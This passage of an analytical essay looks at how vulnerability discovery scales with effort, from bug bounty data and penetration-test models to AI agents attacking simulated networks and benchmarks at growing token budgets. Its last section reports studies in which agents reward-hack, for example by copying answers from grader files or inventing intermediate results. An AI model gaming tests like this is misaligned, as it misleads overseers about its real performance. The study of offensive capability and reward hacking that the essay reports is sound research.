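Apart from this limit, the fitted curve implies that the more flaws a researcher had found, the more likely they were to find another. By this fit, 28% of researchers with one find went on to a second, while 84% of those with ten went on to an eleventh. (Another fit in the same preprint, to the tail of finds per researcher, has an exponent of 1.63 and gives 32% and 86%.)

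The average chance of going on to another find can rise even if nobody improves with practice. Suppose that after each find, 90 out of 100 researchers have a 10% chance of making another, and the other ten have a 90% chance. Only 18% of the hundred get from a first find to a second, but about 90% of those who reach a fifth get to a sixth, because nearly all of them are from the persistent ten. Each person's chance could even fall with every find while the average rises, because the less persistent researchers drop out first. Telling these cases apart would require data on how many hours each person spent, which Maillart and colleagues acknowledge they didn't have.

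People may also stop because moving on pays better. Within one scheme, doubling the number of finds multiplied a researcher's total reward by about 2.6, but only about 28% as many researchers reached the doubled number. The expected payoff (the reward times the chance of reaching it) therefore fell by about 27% with each doubling. When Maillart and colleagues counted each researcher's finds across all the schemes, the chance of a k-th find fell only as k^(−1.05), and the expected payoff rose by about 14% per doubling. A researcher who wants to earn more therefore has reason to try several companies, even if the first one's software still has plenty of flaws within reach.

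### Why do finds slow as a scheme ages?

As with OpenBSD, a slowdown may reflect less searching. Slower recruitment alone could explain the exponents from HackerOne. Suppose that finds within a scheme grow over time as h^1.10, where h is the number of researchers, as they do across schemes. For total finds to grow with the scheme's age t as t^0.6, h must then grow as about t^0.55, so a scheme that has doubled in age has about 46% more researchers. Each newcomer would add at least as many finds as earlier ones did, and the flaws would not have become harder to find.

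New schemes may draw researchers away from existing ones. In 1,212 monthly observations, Maillart and colleagues found that existing schemes received fewer reports in months when more new schemes opened. When they compared each scheme with itself over time, a newly opened scheme lost about 1.2 reports a month for each new competitor. The loss shrank as schemes aged and reached zero at about 16 months. They had expected older schemes to lose more, since researchers should have had less left to find there.

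Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found that new schemes had no significant effect on the number of reports existing schemes received. They used HackerOne's records of both private and public schemes, with more than 3,800 observations from August 2014 to January 2020. Their more convincing explanation for the difference from the earlier analysis is that private schemes admit only invited researchers, so they have a more stable group of searchers and may lose fewer of them to new competitors. They also object that the earlier analysis may have cause and effect backwards, because companies might open schemes when they see existing ones getting many reports. But new schemes would then coincide with more reports elsewhere, which would tend to hide a loss rather than create one.

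Sridhar and Ng found that schemes receive fewer valid reports as they get older, which they attribute to bugs becoming harder to find. Ng worked for HackerOne, whose business depends on convincing customers that old schemes are still worth paying for, so this result goes against the company's interest. A company running a scheme may be able to offset the decline by opening more of its code to researchers. Their analysis explains only 40% of the variation in reports and leaves out both the severity of the flaws and the amount of code open to search. It also counts reports per month rather than per hour of searching, so slower recruitment of researchers could also explain the decline.

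The size of the reward also affects how many flaws people report. Sridhar and Ng estimate that a 10% higher bounty brings only 1% to 2% more reports, which suggests that money is not the main motive. At that rate, tripling the bounty would bring 12% to 25% more. In July 2024, Google raised its payments for the most serious flaws by up to 200%. Reports of the most severe flaws then rose sharply, according to an academic study described in Help Net Security's *How to get better results from bug bounty programs without wasting money* (2025). Both results can be right if higher payments mainly redirect people towards serious flaws. If the higher payments caused the rise, researchers could have found more of these flaws before July 2024.

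### What duplicate reports reveal

Independent reports of the same flaw can help to estimate how many flaws exist. Suppose that two independent searches find n₁ and n₂ flaws and have m of them in common. The second search found a share m/n₁ of the first one's flaws. If it found the same share of all flaws, the total is

n₁n₂ / m

Ecologists use the same formula to count animals. They mark the ones they catch, release them, and see how many marked ones turn up in the next catch.

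The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Even when they aren't, two independent searches of n trials each amount to one search of 2n trials. The second search therefore adds S(2n) − S(n) new flaws, and the rest of its finds are rediscoveries. The table applies this to the three hypothetical programs from earlier, with 1,000 trials in each search.

| Program | Found by each search | Found by both | Share rediscovered | Estimated total | True total |
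|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 flaws, equal chances | 202 | 128 | 63% | 320 | 320 |
| 320 flaws, log-even chances | 108 | 98 | 91% | 119 | 320 |
| Endless list, chances falling as 1/rank² | 43 | 25 | 58% | 74 | No limit |

In the log-even program, the second search rediscovers 91% of the flaws found by the first, but about 200 flaws are still hidden after both searches. In the program with equal chances, it rediscovers only 63%, and 43 are still hidden. A high rate of rediscovery means that another search of the same kind would add little, but many flaws may still remain.

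Rediscovery rates from real software are even harder to interpret. In a study of Microsoft's security bulletins, Andy Ozment found 14 rediscovered vulnerabilities, or 7.69% of those listed. Companies fix flaws after the first report, which ends the chance of a second, so this small overlap may not mean that the supply of flaws is enormous. A flaw that Microsoft repaired after three months could be rediscovered only during those months, while both searches in the table ran to the end on unrepaired software.

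Sivagnanam, Atefi and colleagues cite Ozment's figure in *On the Benefits of Bug Bounty Programs* (2021), but they had far more data. They collected 21,422 security reports on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, from September 2008 to February 2021. They traced each duplicate report back to the original and concluded that rediscovery is frequent enough to matter.

Sivagnanam and colleagues also compared reports from outside researchers with those from Google's own staff and automated tools, and found that the two groups reported significantly different flaws. This is stronger evidence than the number of finds per person that new searchers find new flaws, because it compares what different groups found in the same software. However, outsiders may look in different places because the bounties reward certain kinds of flaw, so the difference doesn't show that either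 group had found all the flaws it could.

Another 170 vulnerabilities in the Chromium data were discovered because attackers had exploited them. These differed significantly from both the internal and the external reports. The difference may arise because attackers search differently, or because they choose to exploit only some of the flaws they find.

Governments that keep flaws secret for their own use also need to know how often separate searches find the same ones. RAND, an American research institute, studied a private collection of undisclosed flaws and exploits partly for this reason. There may be little point in keeping flaws secret if a government's adversaries hold the same ones, but a small overlap might justify it.

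### How long does it take to break in?

Penetration tests come closer to measuring effort, because the organisers can record what the attackers do. *Security intrusion process* (1997) describes an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously logged their activity. Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) drew on experiments of this kind in *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior*, and proposed that attackers go through three phases. While still learning, they rarely succeed, and then mostly by luck. In the standard phase they succeed much more often. In the innovative phase they have to invent new attacks, and success becomes rare again.

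During the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution. If the average wait is μ hours, the chance that the next breach takes longer than t hours is

e^(−t/μ)

McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*, cite an average of about four hours between breaches for a team of two in Jonsson's experiments, though they were unsure whether this meant four hours each or in total. If the waits are exponential with μ = 4, 37% last longer than four hours and 8% longer than ten. A team that has spent three hours without success is no closer to its next breach than one that has just started. The discovery curve in this phase is therefore a straight line, with about ten breaches in forty hours.

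A straight line suggests that the students didn't noticeably deplete the supply of flaws while their standard attacks lasted. Over all three phases, the curve would be S-shaped, flattening at the end because the attackers had run out of familiar methods, even if the system still had many flaws. The logs would show how many hours the attackers took to reach that point. However, the three phases are a hypothesis, and professional testers might stay in the standard phase much longer because they probably know more methods than students.

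McQueen and colleagues built a model of how long an attacker needs to take over one component of a system. An attacker who already has a working exploit for one of its known flaws takes a day on average and never more than five (a beta distribution). The chance of having such an exploit is

1 − e^(−vm/k)

where v is the number of known flaws in the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has, and k is 9,447, the number of vulnerabilities in the ICAT database at the time. McQueen's team set m at 50 for a novice and 450 for an expert. The formula is almost the same as the one for Q(n), with exploits in place of trials.

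An attacker without a ready exploit tries to find or write one for each known flaw in turn. Each attempt takes 5.8 days on average, and the times follow a gamma distribution, which has no upper limit. If none of the known flaws is usable, the attacker has to wait for a new one or discover one. New flaws arrive at a constant rate of about one a month, so the waiting time follows an exponential distribution. To set the skill levels, one expert looked at 20 vulnerabilities and judged that a novice could exploit 15% of them, a beginner 30%, an intermediate attacker 55% and an expert all of them.

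McQueen and colleagues applied the model to an industrial control system before and after a security upgrade. The upgrade cut the number of known flaws in the most exposed component from 19 to 11. The table gives the expected number of days an attacker would need to take over that component.

| Attacker | 19 known flaws | 11 known flaws | No known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 55.5 | 79.1 | 193.4 |
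| Beginner | 13.2 | 15.2 | 92.0 |
| Intermediate | 6.5 | 7.6 | 45.9 |
| Expert | 2.9 | 3.8 | 21.0 |

Fixing eight of the 19 flaws delays an expert by less than a day, while fixing the other eleven adds another 17 days. (The paper reports that the upgrade lengthened the times by 13% to 30%, but its figures imply 15% to 43%.) The time to a first success depends largely on whether an easy way in remains. It also depends heavily on skill, because an expert with no known flaws to exploit gets in sooner than a novice with 19.

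None of these times comes from real attacks. McQueen and colleagues state that they have not validated the estimates and that their assumption that exploits are spread evenly across flaws is incorrect. They also assume that new flaws constantly arrive, based on Rescorla's inconclusive data, so the model can't be evidence that they do. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt later updated the model for industrial control systems in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*.

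### Two targets or a thousand?

Searchers also have to decide how long to stay with one target. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues compared two strategies using two similarly experienced teams of six volunteers from US Cyber Command. In November 2019, one team spent four working days on a depth-first search of two programs, while the other did a breadth-first search, choosing freely from about a thousand. The teams then swapped strategies for another four days.

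All the targets came from a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, an operating system for routers. For the depth-first search, Nosco and colleagues chose dropbear and uhttpd, two programs that accept network connections by default. In the breadth-first search, team leaders encouraged people to pick targets they could handle in about two hours and to give up quickly if they got stuck. They were to write down what they had learned so that a more experienced teammate could take over.

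Both teams relied mainly on fuzzers. A fuzzer needs a harness, the code or set-up that feeds its inputs into the target, so much of the human work went into building harnesses. The researchers then ran every harness three times, for 24 hours each time, and counted the distinct bugs.

| Team and strategy | Harnesses | Bugs in each of three runs | Average bugs per harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 | 0.33 |
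| Team A, breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 | 0.75 |
| Team B, breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 | 0.72 |
| Team B, depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 | 0.33 |

The breadth-first searches found about eleven times as many bugs as the depth-first searches. They produced about five times as many harnesses, and each harness found about twice as many bugs. They also found several flaws that let a program write outside its allotted memory, which are often serious. The depth-first searches found no flaws of this kind.

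The depth-first teams quickly ran out of easy work. Less experienced members found useful information about the two programs online at the start, but contributed much less for the rest of the week. Other members spent so long on one complicated component that they overlooked the rest of the program. People working on the same target had to keep one another informed to avoid duplicating work, and some tasks could not begin until someone else had finished a different one.

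The statistical evidence is weaker than the size of the gap suggests. Nosco and colleagues required a p-value below 0.020. The combined result (0.002) met this threshold, but the comparisons within each team (0.038 and 0.032) did not. All three p-values treat repeated runs of the same harnesses as separate observations. Repeated runs measure how much luck affects the fuzzer, but not how much groups of people differ. Only two teams took part, and more runs would not make up for that. The team leaders were also investigators who favoured the breadth-first strategy, although they tried not to let this influence their teams.

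Nosco and colleagues concede that a thousand programs contain more bugs than two, and that their two were harder than average, but they argue that this is why a broad search works better. Their argument is reasonable if the goal is to find as many bugs as possible across all programs, and it fits Henk Poley's point about spreading effort over many programs. It doesn't help someone who has to secure one particular program, such as dropbear. Depth-first searches can also succeed with enough time and skill. For example, researchers at Google's Project Zero found 26 bugs in Apple's Safari browser over a year, using tools they had built.

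Neither this experiment nor the bounty data compares one long search with many short ones on the same software. To test this, researchers could give one person six weeks with a program and six people of similar skill one week each, then log everyone's hours and count the distinct flaws each side found. If people stop finding new flaws within a week or so, the six should find more. If finding the hardest flaws requires studying the program for a month, the one person might find flaws that all six miss.

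## Do AI agents find more with larger token budgets?

AI agents usually do better on security tests with larger token budgets, but each doubling of the budget tends to add only about as much as the last. Fuzzers follow the same pattern when they get more machines. But most of the agent tests count how many set tasks an agent solves, not how many distinct flaws it finds in one program. A few studies from 2026 count distinct findings in fixed codebases, and those totals were also still growing when the searches ended.

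### Simulated networks and set challenges

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built two simulated computer networks for agents to attack. The attack on a corporate network has 32 steps, and the attack on an industrial control system has seven. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports AISI's tests of seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, with different token budgets. Performance rose about linearly with the logarithm of tokens, and AISI saw no plateau. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

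Newer models did better on the same budget. With 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) averaged 1.7 steps on the corporate network, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026) averaged 9.8. The best single run completed 22. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

If Opus 4.6 made the 59% gain, its average rose from 9.8 steps to about 15.6. On a logarithmic curve, each further step then takes about half as many tokens as the agent has already used. After 10 million tokens, the next step takes about 5 million more, and after 100 million, about 50 million. The average doesn't show whether this is because later steps are harder or because more runs get stuck along the way.

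AISI also worked with Irregular, an AI security company, on shorter challenges that each have a single goal. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, where a turn is one round of the model acting and its tools responding. Both condensed earlier history so that a run could continue after filling the model's working memory. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the large budgets. Overall, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. AISI warns that it had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, so the curves and their plateaus could shift with more data.

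AISI's *More compute, more capability* offers an explanation for the smooth rise. For 78 security challenges and 211 software tasks, AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed with the time a skilled person would take. The number of tokens grew roughly in proportion to human time, with a fitted exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. Suppose that a test has as many tasks that take one to two hours as tasks that take two to four hours, and so on. Each doubling of the budget then brings about the same number of tasks within reach, just as a log-even spread of flaws produces a logarithmic discovery curve. (AISI also gives round figures of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for an hour-long one. These imply a steeper relationship than the fitted exponent, so they are only a loose guide.)

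The token budget can greatly change how capable a model appears. AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models succeed 80% of the time on security tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, the estimate rises to about 14 hours.

### What does each success cost?

At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 for easy challenges to nearly $100 for a few hard ones.

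Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. On difficult challenges, this cost fell and then rose as budgets grew. It is high at very small budgets because hardly any attempts succeed. AISI attributes the later rise to runs that have already made a fatal mistake, followed a fruitless path or met a problem the model can't solve.

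Logarithmic growth would produce a similar curve even if no run got permanently stuck. In the invented example below, each doubling of the budget raises the success rate by five percentage points, and every run uses its whole budget.

| Budget per run (million tokens) | Success rate | Million tokens per success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100 |
| 2 | 6% | 33 |
| 4 | 11% | 36 |
| 8 | 16% | 50 |
| 16 | 21% | 76 |
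| 32 | 26% | 123 |

On any logarithmic curve, the number of successes per token peaks when the success rate is about 1.4 times the gain per doubling. Here that is a success rate of about 7%, at a budget of a little over two million tokens. Many runs of this length will therefore produce the most successes for a given total number of tokens, but most of those successes will be repeats on the easiest tasks. A task that takes 20 million tokens of continuous work still requires a long run.

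### What is being counted?

An agent's success rate is the share of a fixed list of tasks it solves, while a fuzzer's total is a count of distinct flaws in one program. The expected number of tasks solved is still a sum of S-shaped curves, like a fuzzer's total, because it adds up each task's chance of being solved within the budget.

But the test's designers chose the tasks, so the curve would change if AISI replaced its easiest challenges with harder ones, even if the agents stayed the same. The number of tasks is also known in advance, so the curve can't exceed 100%, whereas nobody knows in advance how many flaws a program contains. The simulated networks measure something different, because each step depends on earlier ones.

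Research on repeated attempts uses the same sum. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky et al., 2024) gave models many separate attempts at each task and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, one coding model solved 15.9% with a single attempt and 56% with 250, an average gain of about five percentage points per doubling of attempts. If every issue had had the same 15.9% chance per attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97% of them, so the issues must have differed greatly in difficulty.

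Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explain how these differences shape the curve. For a single task, as for a single flaw, the chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially as k grows. Averaged over a whole test, failures shrink much more slowly. In data on mathematics problems, and on attempts to make models comply with harmful requests, the pattern was approximately

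−log(average success rate) ≈ a · k^(−b)

Once most tasks have been solved, the left side is close to the share still unsolved. With b = 0.3, for example, each doubling of attempts removes only about 19% of that share.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that this pattern appears if the density of tasks with success probability p is proportional to p^(b−1) for very small p. When b is below one, the density rises as p approaches zero, and as b approaches zero the distribution approaches the log-even spread. For one model, Llama 3 8B Instruction Tuned, failures shrank faster than any power law would predict, because every harmful request eventually succeeded and there were no extremely hard cases to slow the curve down.

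A fixed list also makes forecasting easier. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the success rates of single attempts, including the number of tasks on which no attempt has succeeded, and calculate the rest of the curve from that distribution. On artificial data, the error in b was about a tenth of what they got by fitting a line to the curve itself. A tester looking for flaws in a program can't use the same method directly, because nobody knows how many flaws haven't been found.

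The theory assumes that attempts are independent, but an agent in one long run builds on its earlier work. AISI's comparison with human working time suggests that the S-shape may also arise because a task needs a certain amount of work, and the agent is unlikely to succeed before doing it. Luck across many attempts and work within one attempt can both produce a logarithmic curve, so we can't identify the cause from the shape alone.

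### Where do the curves flatten?

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger budgets also help outside security. They ran six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on tasks from five benchmarks. Each model attempted each task ten times and was told whether each answer was right in only five of those runs. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. The paper also includes AISI's results for 71 security challenges and for the simulated corporate network.

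They call a curve flat if it rose by less than about 0.3 percentage points over the last doubling of the budget, which is equivalent to one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all ten models tested on the security challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. But the rule is lenient. With five runs on each of 71 challenges, a model counts as still improving if just two of its 355 runs succeed in the second half of the budget.

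On the corporate network, two of five models levelled off within 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 had probably reached the limit of its ability. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's model from April 2026, levelled off at a high average, with fewer steps left to complete. AISI had seen no plateau in its earlier tests, but that pattern doesn't hold for every model.

On the other benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual budget in published tests with a larger one. The gains are averages over the six models.

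| Benchmark | Increase in token budget | Gain (points) | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1M to 10M | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 to 5M | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 7.3M to 10M | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16M to 30M | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10M | 0.3 | 0.03 |

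McFadyen and colleagues conclude that agents have little room to improve on either software benchmark beyond the usual token budgets. The SWE-Bench Pro results fit this conclusion, but TerminalBench scores rose little mainly because the budget grew by less than half a doubling. Per doubling, they rose nearly as much as FrontierMath scores, though the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve tasks and varied widely between models.

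To save tokens, the researchers stopped a run after the model gave at least three equivalent answers in a row. Even when the model was told that its answers were wrong, this rule ended 99% of the unsuccessful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 92% on Humanity's Last Exam, 86% on FrontierMath and 61% on TerminalBench. In these runs, the models stopped producing new answers well before they ran out of tokens, though some might have given a different answer if the run had continued.

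Feedback helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where answers after the first added 25.2 points when the model learned whether it was right and 9.3 when it didn't. On SWE-Bench Pro, they added 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically significant difference on the other three benchmarks. The researchers could not make this comparison for the security tasks, because agents there always learned whether they had succeeded. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where agents can check their own work, for example by running an exploit.

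This kind of curve also can't fall, because a run counts as solved if any of its answers is right. Without feedback, models sometimes reached a correct answer and then replaced it with a worse one, most often on HealthBench. A user who received only the final answer would have benefited less from the extra tokens.

### One long run or ten shorter ones?

McFadyen and colleagues also compared serial and parallel search on their five benchmarks. They either gave each benchmark's full token budget to one run or divided it equally among ten, counting a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded.

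| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs | Total budget at which ten runs overtake one |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | About 23,000 tokens |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | About 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M to 10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M to 30M |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M to 10M |

Separate runs helped most on the two question-answering benchmarks, where an attempt can be short. On the others, an agent has to read files, run programs or build something before it can succeed, and each separate run repeats that groundwork. On SWE-Bench Pro, ten runs overtook one only when each had more than two million tokens. Greybox fuzzers that don't share saved inputs also waste effort by repeating work.

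Newer models generally gained less from separate runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run than with separate runs. The comparison also assumes that someone can recognise the correct answer among ten. That is realistic for an exploit that either works or doesn't, but less so for medical advice.

### When a larger budget barely helps

Agents miss some flaws even with generous budgets. In *Discovery or Memorization?*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 132 business-logic flaws, where an application breaks its own rules about who may do what. In one, a user with read-only access could create a token with administrator powers. Such flaws cause no crash, and the application's response looks normal. The researchers removed product names and other clues so that agents couldn't recall a published flaw. With limits of 20 minutes and $5, the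 best of six agents succeeded in 23% of its attempts.

Yang and colleagues then chose ten flaws that all six had failed to find and raised the limits to 60 minutes and $50. They added two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Only eight of the 160 scheduled runs succeeded, and seven of the ten flaws stayed unsolved. The model providers' safeguards blocked 21 runs, including all 20 with GPT-6 Astra, so the test did not measure what that model could do.

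Five of the eight successful runs finished within the original limits, so they did not need the extra budget. They may have succeeded because the agent got another attempt or because GPT-5.6 Sol was a stronger model. The other three used more than the original time and money.

This result is compatible with AISI's, although the return looks far worse. AISI's 8% is a share of all its tasks, while Yang and colleagues started with flaws that six agents had already failed on. They also only tripled the time limit, which is about 1.6 doublings.

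The kind of flaw probably matters too. In the main test, 35% of failures happened because the agent didn't work out the rule that the application was supposed to enforce. In one run with the larger budget, the model Kimi K2.6 made 138 tool calls but kept returning to unsupported guesses about past vulnerabilities, and a longer run of this kind only adds more such guesses.

In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined how agents spend their tokens on CyberGym, a benchmark of real flaws in C and C++ programs. The agent must produce an input that crashes the program. Four agents each tried ten tasks in five configurations, for a total of 200 runs. Finding and understanding code took 43% of all tokens, and reasoning about flaws and how to trigger them took 17%.

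In the 67 failed runs, working out the flaw and its trigger was a larger obstacle than finding and understanding code. Lu and colleagues gave each failed run one point and divided it equally among the obstacles they identified in that run. The first obstacle received 40% of the points and the second 28%. In 38 of the failed runs, there was no sign that the agent had received the result of even one test input.

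The software that connects a model to its tools also made a large difference. Three of the agents used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the cheapest of them solved the most tasks. Without add-ons, OpenCode solved all ten tasks for $8.58 ($0.86 per success), EnIGMA solved five for $21.06 ($4.21 per success), and Cybench solved five for $49.34 ($9.87 per success). Failed attempts often run until the time limit, so a high cost is partly a result of failure. The exact cost ratios are uncertain because there were only ten tasks and each was run once.

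### Distinct findings in fixed codebases

In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) counted distinct findings as they repeated the same search on one codebase. Their system uses rules drawn from past security fixes to pick out suspicious places in a program, and a language model then judges each one. They ran it ten times on an old version of Pillow, a Python library for images. Each run gave the small model gpt-5-mini the same 8,115 places to judge and cost about $161.

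| Number of scans | Distinct locations reported, on average | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 134 | $161 |
| 2 | 166 | $322 |
| 3 | 184 | $483 |
| 5 | 208 | $805 |
| 10 | 243 | $1,610 |

Doubling from one scan to two added 32 locations, and doubling from five to ten added about 35. Over this range, growth was close to logarithmic. The cost of each new location rose from about $1.20 in the first scan to $5 in the second and about $29 in the tenth.

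Wu and colleagues use Chao2, a relative of Chao1 that counts how many scans each finding appears in, to estimate that this system could report about 302 locations in total. If each doubling of the number of scans kept adding about 35 locations, the count would pass 302 before the fortieth scan. Like estimates from Chao1, this one could be too low, and ten scans aren't enough to tell.

The total is also not a count of confirmed flaws. The old version of Pillow contained 21 vulnerabilities that people later disclosed and fixed, but only five were among the places the model judged. The ten scans together reported four of those five, while a typical scan reported one. More scans could not find the other 16, because the rules never picked them out or a filter removed them before the model could judge them.

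Larger models mostly reported the same locations as gpt-5-mini. One scan with GPT-5.5 cost about $900 and reported 127 locations, fewer than the average gpt-5-mini scan. The ten gpt-5-mini scans together covered 97% to 99% of the locations reported by GPT-5.5 and two other strong models. This result may be specific to a system that specifies exactly where the model should look.

Findings that appear in only one scan may also be less reliable. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by a company that sells code scanners, ran each model five times on the same JavaScript code. Of the flaws that both a model and Snyk's own scanner reported, 85% appeared in all five runs. Of the models' other reports, only 14% did, and half appeared once. Some of these other reports may be real flaws that Snyk's scanner missed. The study also counts a report on a different line as a new finding, so one flaw may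 count several times. Some of the extra findings from repeated scans could therefore be false alarms or duplicates.

*PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) has a better check on whether findings are real. The researchers took old versions of 20 open-source projects and listed 2,457 bugs, not specifically security flaws, that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. They then asked agents to search the old versions, running two of the ten models at several levels of reasoning effort. The table shows the results for one of the two, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

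| Reasoning effort | Cost | Bugs reported | Share of the 2,457 known bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $8 | 2,027 | 5.3% |
| Medium | $15 | 2,774 | 7.6% |
| High | $55 | 5,017 | 13.0% |
| Extra high | $131 | 6,636 | 17.3% |

This is the closest measurement to a discovery curve for a model that reasons longer. Over four doublings of cost, the share of known bugs found rose by about 2.5 percentage points per doubling at first and 3.4 at the end, slightly faster than logarithmic growth. Precision, the share of reports that match a known bug, stayed at about 7%. Most of the unmatched reports were probably real bugs, though. A panel of other language models confirmed 84% of the unmatched reports sampled from nine models, and its verdicts agreed well with the researchers'. However, the totals combine 20 projects, and each setting except medium had only one run.

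A rough comparison using the same data shows no clear advantage for either more reasoning or more runs at a budget of about $30. On average, a second run at medium effort repeats 57% of the first run's findings, so two runs together should report about 4,000 distinct bugs for $30. Interpolation between medium and high effort suggests that a single $30 run would also report about 4,000.

In both cases, the researchers had divided each project into small groups of files and run a separate session for each group. When they instead used a single session to search each whole project, GPT-5.6 Luna reported only 65 bugs across all 20 projects, for about $1. The agents stopped long before they had found everything they could, so a low count from one session is poor evidence that a program has few bugs left.

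Paina and colleagues found that repeated runs fit a statistical model with a stable core of common findings and an infinite pool of rare ones. The model assumes that the pool is infinite, so a good fit doesn't show that it is. In these runs, different agents tended to find and miss the same bugs. Other AI models found 87% of the known bugs that all nine GPT-5.6 Luna runs in one set had found, but only 5% of those that none of the nine had found. The best single run, by GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort, cost $1,185 and found only 20.8% of the bugs that the maintainers later fixed.

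## Does longer search turn up more unintended strategies?

AI agents often exploit flaws in a task more when they work on it for longer, but the studies so far don't show that they find more distinct ways to do so. Most studies record how often a model takes a shortcut, or how far its visible score exceeds its real performance. Some lengthen the work by giving the agent more rounds on the same program, others by adding tasks or making them harder, and a few by changing how much the model reasons. In all of them, researchers asked the models to do a task rather than to look for flaws.

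### More rounds of work on the same program

In SpecBench, Zhao and colleagues define the reward-hacking gap as the share of visible tests a program passes minus the share of held-out tests it passes. To see how the gap changes during a search, they had an outer program call a coding agent repeatedly. Each call is one search step, which lasts up to ten minutes (twenty for compilers) and produces a new version of the software.

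The agents were Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, and OpenCode, an open-source tool run with several other models. The researchers paired these agents with three search methods. AIDE, which picked the lookup table in the compiler run, builds on the version with the highest visible score and can branch off in new directions. Linear always builds on the latest version. Autoresearch also follows a single line but keeps the best-scoring version.

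The typical gap, averaged over the middle half of runs, never closed. OpenCode had the largest gap for most of the search, while Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps that grew in later steps. The typical gap grew late in the search under AIDE and Linear but stayed flatter under Autoresearch. The worst gaps, at the 90th percentile, persisted and often widened. In the final results, Claude Code's gap was about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three methods.

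Zhao and colleagues plot the gap at each step without giving values, but their appendix includes figures from an earlier study. In that study, three models worked on 43 programs for graphics processors and ten algorithmic problems, for 100 steps each. For the graphics programs, the agent saw how fast its code ran in isolation, and the researchers separately checked whether the code sped up the training of a whole model. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100. The gap grew by an average of about 9.5 points per doubling of steps, though two figures are too few to tell whether the growth was logarithmic.

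These gaps don't measure the number of strategies, and they can widen even if the agent never cheats. A program that doesn't work at all fails both sets of tests, so its gap is zero. If an agent improves a program from 50% to 100% on the visible tests and from 40% to 60% on the held-out ones, the gap grows from 10 to 40 points, even though the program does better on both sets. Similarly, faster graphics code may not speed up training if most of the training time goes to something else.

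One of Zhao and colleagues' checks shows how large a gap between visible and held-out test scores can arise without overfitting to the visible tests. They tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and that nobody had developed against SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points that arose mostly because it accepted invalid programs that a compiler should reject. The median gap for AIDE runs on the same task was 55 points. When the researchers sorted the agents' programs by type of failure, deliberate exploits were rare, while unhandled edge cases and features that failed in combination were much more common.

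Choosing versions by visible score probably explains some of the widening, because a longer search offers more versions to choose from. But the typical gap also grew under Linear, which doesn't choose versions this way, so the agents' own edits must also have raised visible scores faster than held-out ones.

### Longer chains of tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on chains of up to seven tasks, each using the output of the one before. In one chain, the model finds a suspicious period in a log, extracts the matching record numbers and looks up those records. The tasks could be done honestly, but they also offered shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader or inventing an intermediate result. Automatic rules flagged these shortcuts in the models' logs.

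Exploit rates were low for chains of one or two tasks, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. But chain length differs from reasoning length, because an agent with more tasks has more opportunities to cheat even if it thinks no longer about each one. If every task had an independent 2% chance of an exploit, 9.6% of five-task chains would contain at least one.

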